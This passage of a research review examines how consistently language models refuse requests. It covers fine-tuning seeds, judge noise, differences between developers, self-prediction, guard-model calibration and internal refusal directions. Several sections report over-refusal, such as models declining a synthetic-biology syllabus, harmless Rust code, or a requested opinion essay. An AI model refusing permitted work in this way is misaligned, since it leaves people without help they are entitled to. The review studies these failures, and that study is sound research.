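The other source is the judge, which caused at least 9 of Qwen2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0. Qwen2.5 gave five identical replies to 154 prompts, and the judge was inconsistent on 9 of them (5.8%). At that rate, the judge would produce about 51 flips across all 876 prompts, well over half of the total. For Llama, the judge was inconsistent on only 1 of 643 such prompts, which suggests that it caused one or two of about 45 flips. These extrapolations are crude, but the share of flips caused by the judge clearly differs between models.

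Larsen also recalculated the flip rate for two models using only replies that two judges labelled the same way, and it fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the difference as judge error, since this filter also removes replies that really are borderline and keeps any mistakes that both judges make.

In the earlier formulas, all of these flips belong to the mean member entropy, but an experimenter who took only one reply per member would mistake them for disagreement between members. For example, if five identical copies each refuse a prompt with probability 0.9, the vote will be split 41% of the time.

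### Repeated fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) checked how much safety tests of this effect vary by chance. They trained copies of a model that differed only in their training seed, which makes the copies a real ensemble.

They used LoRA to fine-tune a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two general-purpose datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. Further runs on answers that the Llama model had written itself brought the total to 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench and scored its harmfulness as the share of requests it fulfilled.

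The largest gap was for Llama after four passes through Dolly, where the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. These scores seem to come from replies sampled at temperature 0.7, so random token choice probably contributed to the gap.

A gap of 0.09 means that at least 40 of the 440 requests had different outcomes in the two most extreme copies. The number could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. For example, two models that each refuse 100 requests have the same score, but they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 200 requests. Fraser and colleagues report only averages, and their one example of a prompt with both outcomes comes from sampling a single model twice.

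*Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) defines *arbitrariness* as the share of inputs that get conflicting labels from any two models in a group, and measures it in toxicity classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds. Applied to refusals, it would measure disagreement on individual prompts, and would be 0% in the first case above and 45% in the second.

Seeds can have a larger effect than Fraser and colleagues found. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained LoRA adapters for eight chat models on five harmless datasets, with three seeds for each combination. The three adapters' rates of compliance with harmful requests differed by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. Decoding always used the most likely token, so sampling cannot explain the gap. The test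 had 288 harmful requests, so in the largest case two adapters treated at least 75 of them differently.

Three adapters on one base model form a small LoRA ensemble, so the members of such an ensemble can disagree widely over harmful requests. In the earlier experiment, Gemma's adapters almost always all refused the blatantly harmful prompts, but that agreement may not hold after every kind of fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues report totals instead of comparing the adapters prompt by prompt.

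Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared refusals on individual prompts in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They found that a new seed for safety training barely changed which prompts a small model refused (a correlation of 0.984), while a new pretraining run changed this noticeably (0.811). Seeds could still change the overall refusal rate, because one copy can refuse every prompt less often than another while both refuse the same prompts least. If larger models behave similarly, a LoRA ensemble would miss much of the variation in refusals, since its members share one pretraining run.

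### Models from different developers

Refusal rates can differ widely between developers. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested many companies' models on the same biology prompts and found refusal rates ranging from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) compared models scenario by scenario. A *model specification* is a developer's written account of how its models should behave. The researchers suspected that models disagree most where these rules conflict or leave something out, so they looked for disagreement and then checked the rules for these problems.

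The researchers started with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "national sovereignty". Language models then wrote requests in which two of these values conflict. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. After filtering, more than 300,000 distinct scenarios remained.

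Twelve models answered them: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale for each of the two values, from 0 (the answer strongly opposes the value) to 6 (it strongly favours it), and the researchers used the scales to score every answer. The disagreement on a scenario is the larger of the two standard deviations:

disagreement = max( SD of the scores for value 1, SD of the scores for value 2 )

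A scenario counted as high-disagreement if the standard deviation of the models' scores was 1.5 or above. For example, the standard deviation is exactly 1.5 if six models score 5 on a value and the other six score 2. More than 70,000 scenarios showed substantial divergence across most of the models.

To find out whether disagreement predicts problems in the rules, Zhang and colleagues turned to OpenAI's published specification and its five models. Three language models acted as judges, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five models under test. A majority vote decided whether each answer complied. Answers that the judges found ambiguous counted as failures. Each row of the table covers 1,000 scenarios:

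| Scenarios | At least one OpenAI model fails | All five fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The middle column is weak evidence about the rules, because five different answers are more likely than five similar ones to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if models try several different approaches and all of them break the rules, perhaps no approach would have satisfied the rules. Such failures were 4.6 times as common in scenarios that divided the OpenAI models as in random ones. Their rate rose from 0.7% at the lowest level of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest.

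Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which scenarios a rule-writer should read first. It is a poor test of any single scenario, since even at the highest level of disagreement, only 9.7% of scenarios made all five models fail. That share depends heavily on the judges. It rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough to count as a failure, and pairs of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers.

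A failure by all five models also doesn't prove that the rules are at fault, because a clear rule can be hard to follow when a user pressures the model to break it. Zhang and colleagues support their interpretation with examples, including one where giving the information would carry some risk but refusing would violate an instruction to assume that users have good intentions.

Zhang and colleagues also found that all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. They argue that these refusals violated the specification's instruction to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion. This is disputable because the specification also asks for factual accuracy, but if the refusals were a violation, checking for disagreement between the models would have missed it.

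The disagreement score compares the values that models' answers favour, so it can be high even when every model refuses. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself while others offered no alternative. The judges found all of these answers compliant.

Some of the disagreements were about whether to refuse, and they exposed over-refusals. Claude 4 Opus refused to outline a course of study in synthetic biology, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute such differences mainly to a separate safety filter on Opus, so the models themselves may not have differed on this request. These are individual examples, and they did not measure how often a refusal is wrong when models disagree about refusing.

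### What disagreement about refusing means

Models may disagree about whether to refuse for at least three reasons. They may lack knowledge that would settle the question, in which case more training could help. The rules may be unclear and need rewriting. Or the models may have different but settled values, and someone has to choose between them. Only the first is epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense.

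The best argument that missing knowledge explains this variation is that judging whether a request is dangerous takes knowledge of the world, such as what a chemical is used for or what a technical term means. Training data includes little about rare subjects, so copies of a model may generalise differently on them, just as they give different answers to obscure trivia questions.

One of the splits that Zhang and colleagues found looks like an example. When a user asked for code with "unsafe" types in the programming language Rust, where "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term, the larger models refused and the smaller ones recognised the request as harmless. The larger models presumably know more about Rust, so caution from safety training is a more likely cause than ignorance, as Zhang and colleagues also suggest.

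Cao and colleagues provide more systematic evidence that fine-tuned copies of a model can differ in what they refuse without losing the information that a request is harmful. They trained simple classifiers on the original chat models' internal activity to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the classifiers still separated the two almost perfectly in every version (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. The separation shrank only at the last position before the reply, where the versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

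This doesn't rule out missing knowledge on harder prompts. On harmless requests written to look harmful, the same classifiers were much less reliable even in the original models (AUROC 0.67 to 0.93). Ensemble members are more likely to disagree on prompts like these than on obviously harmful ones. A classifier also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

**Unclear rules.** The main evidence that unclear rules contribute to the variation is that refusals are least consistent where people would also struggle to say what the rule is. Larsen sorted the prompts by topic and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. Of 112 requests involving copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but leaves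 it uncertain whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. The stress test of OpenAI's specification also supports this explanation, since models diverged more where all of their answers broke the rules.

Lack of knowledge could also explain the copyright result, since a model that has memorized only part of a passage may give a partial answer however it interprets the rule. Larsen also assigned the topics by keyword after the experiment, and the replies came from single models rather than ensembles.

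If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested this on a different task. Four models judged whether settling a legal requirement needed human-like judgement or only a fixed computer check. More detailed instructions with worked examples cut the share of requirements on which the models disagreed from 65% to 34% for the EU's AI Act, and from 52% to 32% for guidance from FINRA, which oversees American brokers.

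The new agreement was often wrong. On the 71 requirements where the instructions turned disagreement into a unanimous answer, that answer was right 57.7% of the time, up from 49.3% for the original majority. Where the models had agreed without help, they were right 88.8% of the time. When Rhodes replaced the worked examples with other correct ones, the models came to agree on a partly different set of requirements, and were right on 75.9% of them. These percentages are approximate because another language model supplied the correct labels. A developer who rewrites a refusal policy would still need to check whether the models now make the right decisions, because more agreement could mean that they share a new mistake.

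Rhodes argues that the original disagreement did not reflect real ambiguity, because models facing real ambiguity should hedge and give stable answers when someone rewords the question. Instead they gave opposite labels and often reversed themselves. On disputed requirements, Claude Opus changed its label after a neutral rewording 33% of the time, compared with 5% on clear ones. The reversals are good evidence that the models were not applying a stable rule. The opposite labels are weaker evidence, because the instructions forbade hedging and the models answered at temperature 0. A model that gave a label 51% probability would have produced the same one-word answer as a model that gave it 99%. Rhodes also concedes that some of the disputed requirements really are ambiguous.

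**Different but settled values.** Developers make different choices about risk, and more information would not necessarily make their models agree. The best evidence is that models differ by developer. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to emphasise ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Refusal rates on the same biology prompts also ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, which is hard to explain by ignorance alone, though the models may differ in knowledge as well as policy.

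In an earlier survey, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear moral choices and 680 ambiguous ones. Most models were uncertain about the ambiguous choices, but several, including GPT-4 and Claude, usually favoured one side by about 80% to 20%. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 also tended to favour the same side as one another (all correlations at least 0.75), but agreed much less with a group of mostly open models (correlations at most 0.28). Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences gave the models these leanings.

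Their method can distinguish a settled preference from a choice that depends on the wording. They asked each question in six forms and sampled several replies to each. They then calculated the average entropy of the model's choice when the wording stays fixed, and how far the choices under each wording diverge from their average across wordings. These are calculated in the same way as mean member entropy and mutual information, with wordings in place of ensemble members. A model with a settled preference scores low on both.

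The same check would work for refusals, together with three others. The table sets out what each explanation predicts:

| Test | Missing knowledge | Unclear rules | Settled values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add relevant facts to the prompt | The models converge | Little change | Little change |
| Add a precise rule to the prompt | Little change | The models converge | They converge only if they put the rule above their own values |
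| Resample and reword the prompt | Individual models often waver | Individual models often waver | Each model keeps its decision |
| Retrain with a new seed | Decisions may change | Decisions may change | Decisions stay the same |

The last test, retraining, matters because a model can consistently refuse or answer a prompt without its developer having chosen that response. If the rules are unclear, one training run may produce a model that refuses the prompt and another may produce one that answers it, and each model may respond the same way however the question is worded. Retraining would show that nobody had chosen either response, which resampling and rewording would miss. The differences of up to 26 points between seeds in Cao and colleagues' experiment are of this kind, since the models had the same developer and the same data.

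The members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble all learn from one developer's policy, so differences in settled values are an unlikely explanation for a split among them. Such differences could plausibly explain a split between models from different developers, and that split may not involve any mistake. If one company allows a biology question and another prohibits it, a model that answers and a model that refuses can both be following their rules correctly. A researcher who wants to use their disagreement to find wrong refusals first has to decide which company's policy to use when labelling refusals as right or wrong.

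## Self-predicted refusal and internal signals of refusal

An ensemble takes several training runs, so its disagreement is worth measuring only if it adds something to what a single model can provide. It takes less compute to measure a single model's refusal probabilities, sample its responses repeatedly, or ask it whether it will refuse.

### Predicting one's own refusals

In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) asked four models whether they would refuse a request and how sure they were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each model then received the same request in a new conversation, with no record of its prediction. The 300 requests covered ten topics, such as weapons and fraud, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Each request also had two paraphrases, so every model received at least 900 prompts.

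Gondil scores the predictions with *d′* ("d-prime"), a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of refused requests that the model had predicted it would refuse. The false alarm rate is the share of answered requests that it had predicted it would refuse. The function z is the bell-curve conversion written as Φ⁻¹ in the formulas for agreement-on-the-line. If a model guesses, the two rates are equal and d′ is 0. With a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, d′ is 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56.

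A model can separate the two groups well and still predict refusal too often. The *criterion* measures this leaning, and is negative for a model that leans towards predicting refusal:

criterion = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate))

| Model | d′ | Criterion | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy at top confidence | Share of predictions at top confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
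| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.51 | −0.42 | 93.0% | 0.048 | 96.4% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.25 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 0.017 | 98.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 88.9% | 0.095 | 89.8% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.29 | −0.86 | 80.0% | 0.216 | 76.3% | 79.1% |

All four models predicted their own refusals far better than chance. Sonnet 4 missed only 3 of its roughly 240 refusals, but it also predicted 60 that did not happen. Llama separated refusals from answers about as well as the Claude models, but it predicted refusal so often that it had the lowest accuracy.

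Stated confidence helped identify Sonnet 4.5's errors. The model made about 13 errors in its 769 most confident predictions and about 26 in the other 131, so sending those 131 requests to a person would have caught two thirds of its errors. The same policy would have missed 80% of GPT-5.2's errors, because the model made them at its top confidence level. Llama was less accurate in its most confident predictions than it was overall.

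These results depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counts partial refusals, such as declining one part of a request and helping with another. If only full refusals count, GPT-5.2's accuracy falls to 56.8%, while Llama's hardly changes.

Predictions were much worse near the boundary, where a model refused some versions of a request and answered others, with d′ falling by 40% to 75%. For GPT-5.2, d′ fell from 1.78 on requests the model consistently answered to 0.51 on those it usually answered. If refusals and answers are equally common and the predictions aren't biased toward either, a d′ of 0.51 corresponds to about 60% accuracy.

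Part of this drop comes from the study's design. Gondil classified each request by how often the model refused its three versions, so a boundary request normally has a two-to-one split. A model that makes the same prediction for all three versions of such a request can be right on at most two of them. GPT-5.2 was right on 66% to 69% of these prompts, and the Claude models on 75% to 79%.

The design also weakens a second finding, that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. With three replies per request, the rate can normally be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the gap is weak evidence for Gondil's interpretation that models are rarely ambivalent. With 20 replies per prompt, Larsen found mixed results on about a quarter of harmful prompts.

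Gondil's harm labels were a poor guide to where refusal was uncertain. The models refused only 0.3% of the "borderline" requests, compared with 57% of the "likely harmful" ones, so Sonnet 4's error rate was higher on the likely harmful requests (20.7%) than on the borderline ones (9.0%).

The study checks a model's prediction only against its behaviour, not against whether it should have refused. If a model predicts that it will refuse "How do I kill a Python process?" and then refuses, the prediction is scored as correct. The 98.3% therefore includes any mistaken refusals that Sonnet 4.5 predicted. The study also doesn't test whether a different model could have predicted the refusals equally well from the wording of the requests, so the results are weak evidence that the models have special access to their own workings.

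For clear-cut requests, self-prediction would be hard for an ensemble to beat, since it takes one extra question and no training. Ensemble disagreement could help more on boundary requests, where self-prediction is weakest.

### Confidence when the documents are inadequate

In *RefusalBench* (not the biology benchmark of the same name), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) measured whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right to decline to answer. They started with 100 questions that all the leading models in their study could answer from a supplied passage, then had language models alter either the question or the passage. Some altered passages give two different figures for a company's revenue, and others no longer contain the name that the question asks for.

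This produced 1,600 test cases. The model should still answer after a mild alteration, but should decline and identify the problem after a stronger one. The models also rated their confidence on a five-level scale, with the top level meaning 90% to 100%.

Every model was badly overconfident. Calibration error ranged from 0.226 to 0.519 for refusals and from 0.406 to 0.580 for answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest error overall (0.286), but its most confident responses were right only 68.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 had the highest (0.546), and its most confident responses were right 40.6% of the time.

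The figures for refusals are better but still poor, and the scoring probably accounts for some of the error. A refusal counts as correct only if the model also identifies the right problem, and models tended to cite missing information whatever the actual problem was. GPT-4o gave the right reason for only 54.1% of its refusals. A model's confidence would be less misleading than these figures suggest if used only to judge whether the model was right to decline.

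Stated confidence would also be a crude way to choose which responses to withhold. Between 73% and 99% of a model's responses were at the top confidence level, and no threshold can separate responses at the same level. The same problem arises when answers tie at a semantic entropy of zero.

The models differed in which mistakes they made. GPT-4o declined 62.8% of the questions it should have answered and answered 4.3% of those it should have declined. For o4-mini, the figures were 17.8% and 21.5%. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other (a correlation of −0.78). Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer made almost no difference.

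Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in both studies, had a calibration error of 0.048 when predicting its own behaviour and 0.286 when judging its own responses. The tasks and confidence scales differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a model can evidently predict its behaviour much better than it can judge whether its responses are right.

### Guard models

For safety refusals, the closest equivalent comes from *guard models*, separate classifiers that label a prompt or a reply as safe or unsafe. Researchers score them against labels from outside the model, so their confidence, unlike self-prediction, bears on whether a prompt should be refused.

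Early guard models were overconfident. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks. The lowest average calibration error was 0.144 for prompts and 0.114 for replies, and several guards made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. Jailbreaks made the problem worse. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 92.8% but a calibration error of 0.349.

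*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared four guard models with six general-purpose chat models on about 1,200 items, half of them harmful. On items outside the guards' known training data, the guards' calibration error averaged 0.13, compared with 0.205 for the chat models. The guards also raised fewer false alarms, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed 50.2%.

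Good calibration did not mean good decisions among the chat models either. On Hu's full benchmark, which adds about 200 items on everyday morality, OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest calibration error of the six (0.127) but missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model. Llama-3.1-8B missed only 8% of the harmful items but flagged 85% of the harmless ones.

Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct. *Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds of every prediction by one number T, chosen to fit a set of labelled examples. For Hu's six chat models, the fitted T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A stated probability of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9, so it becomes 0.93 with T = 2.7 and 0.68 with T = 9. Scaling reduced the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no decisions, because dividing by T never moves a probability across 0.5, and it kept the items in the same order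 of confidence.

Choosing which decisions a person should check depends on the order of the confidence scores. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which each model was least confident, Gemma-2-9B's error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% on the rest. For all six models, the probability of the chosen label ranked errors better than either the model's stated confidence or agreement among five sampled answers, although stated confidence was better calibrated. Sampling one model repeatedly is not an ensemble, but the result suggests comparing any disagreement score with the label probability first.

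Newer guards have lower calibration errors. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, trained one that measures how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text, instead of predicting the label directly. Its average calibration error was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest existing guards. Although it was the best-calibrated guard, it flagged more harmless prompts than Llama Guard 3. On a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "how to kill a mosquito", it passed 87.9% and Llama Guard 3 passed 94.8%.

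Letting a guard reason before it decides may make its confidence scores much less informative. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons first. The label-only guard had a calibration error of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. If reasoning models behave like this when they decide whether to refuse, the ensemble members' probabilities would be almost all zeros and ones, and mutual information would provide little more information than a count of their votes.

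### Whether the two kinds of refusal share a signal

A measure of uncertainty developed for abstention would be more useful if it also worked for safety refusals, because abstention labels are often easier to produce. A researcher can check an answer against a reference, while labelling safety refusals requires a policy and someone to apply it. Whether the measure would work for both depends partly on how much the two behaviours have in common inside the model.

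Researchers study internal signals of refusal by recording a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each layer, at the end of a prompt. They average the activity over prompts the model should decline and subtract the average over comparable prompts it should answer. The result is a *direction* for that kind of refusal. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated.

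In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four prompts, with the same topic and form within each set. One prompt is a request for something the model cannot have learned, such as the phone number of an invented person. Another is a request for something it should not provide, such as private information about a real person. The other two are similar requests that it should answer. The researchers tested three chat models and a further fine-tuned version of each.

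The directions for abstention and safety refusal had cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92 to 0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction midway between them. This second figure adds no information because it is always √((1 + *s*)/2), where *s* is the cosine, and it would be 0.71 even for two unrelated directions (*s* = 0).

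The part specific to each kind of refusal becomes prominent only in the last layers, where the abstention part is linked to words about availability and uncertainty, and the safety part to words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this as "commit-then-specify", meaning that the decision to decline forms before the grounds for it.

Their transfer test is the most relevant to a shared uncertainty signal. They trained a simple classifier to separate one kind of refusal prompt from its answerable counterparts, and applied it to the other kind:

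| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy over six models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstention | Abstention | 95% to 96% |
| Safety refusal | Safety refusal | 82% to 86% |
| Safety refusal | Abstention | 80% to 86% |
| Abstention | Safety refusal | 58% to 63% |

A classifier trained on safety refusals worked about as well on abstention as on safety refusals, but one trained on abstention did only slightly better than chance on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component, while abstention also depends on a later assessment of whether the question is answerable. A simpler possibility is that the classifier trained on abstention learned to recognise invented names, which would explain both its high accuracy on abstention and its poor accuracy on safety refusals.

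### Where the studies disagree

Other studies found much less overlap:

| Study | Models | Cosine between abstention and safety refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Son and colleagues | Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 | 0.70 to 0.79 at the most similar layer |
| Lim and colleagues | Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 3 | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 0.19 |
| Aaliyan | Llama 3.1 | 0.05 on average, 0.18 at most |

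In the 2026 workshop paper *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan concludes that safety refusal and abstention do not share a dominant direction. Interventions that strongly affected Llama's safety refusals left its abstention rate about the same. Less extensive checks on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 gave cosines of −0.04 and 0.12 between the two behaviours' directions.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) treat ambiguous questions as a separate cause of abstention. The direction for ambiguity had a cosine of 0.16 with the direction for missing knowledge and 0.09 with the direction for safety. These values are small, but cosines between random directions in the same model are typically within 0.02 of zero. Intervening on the ambiguity direction changed abstention on unknown facts but not safety refusals, whereas intervening on either of the other two directions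 affected all three behaviours.

The choice of prompts probably explains much of the disagreement. Itai and colleagues and Son and colleagues both matched each prompt the model should decline with a similar answerable one. But Itai and colleagues took their knowledge questions and harmful requests from unrelated datasets, and only Son and colleagues used the same topics for both kinds of refusal. Using the same topics removes irrelevant differences between the two kinds, but it may also make them more alike. For example, a request for an invented person's phone number may trigger some of the model's caution about privacy, because it is still a request for a phone number.

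Son and colleagues checked whether shared wording could explain their result. Wording alone does not, because the answerable prompts resembled one another even more than the refusal prompts did. The researchers also found strong alignment in two newer models and on prompts based on XSTest. The result is therefore unlikely to be purely an artefact, but these checks don't show how large the overlap would be when models abstain on questions about ordinary subjects, such as an obscure film award.

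Models may also represent different reasons for abstaining differently. Lim and colleagues computed separate directions for missing evidence, unsolvable mathematics problems and false premises, and the cosines between them were only 0.24 to 0.57. Even among reasons unrelated to safety, then, a signal that works for one may fail for another.

Abstention and safety refusal can be linked even when the cosine between their directions is low. Lim and colleagues found in all three model families they studied that an intervention aimed at abstention, and derived only from harmless questions, also weakened safety refusals. In Llama 3.1, the effect was about as strong after they removed the overlap between the two directions. Aaliyan's result for the same model seems to conflict with this, but it comes from the reverse test, which intervened on the safety direction and looked for changes in abstention.

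### Using one signal for both

Son and colleagues' classifiers transferred poorly from abstention to safety refusals, the direction a developer would most like to use. At 60% accuracy, a classifier given 100 requests to refuse and 100 to answer would get about 80 of the 200 wrong. Transfer from safety refusals to abstention looks more promising, but it requires safety labels.

Even the classifiers that transferred successfully only separate prompts that a model declines from prompts that it answers, and don't measure uncertainty. Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so the sets contain no mistaken refusals and few doubtful cases. Models could share an internal signal that they are about to decline without sharing one that they are unsure whether to decline or that declining would be a mistake.

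None of these studies used ensemble disagreement. To test whether it carries over, researchers would choose a threshold on factual questions and measure how well the same threshold finds over-refusals and under-refusals on labelled safety prompts. Until someone runs this test, a developer should set and check the threshold separately for each kind of refusal. Lim and colleagues' results are also a reason to repeat the safety tests after any change meant only to improve abstention.
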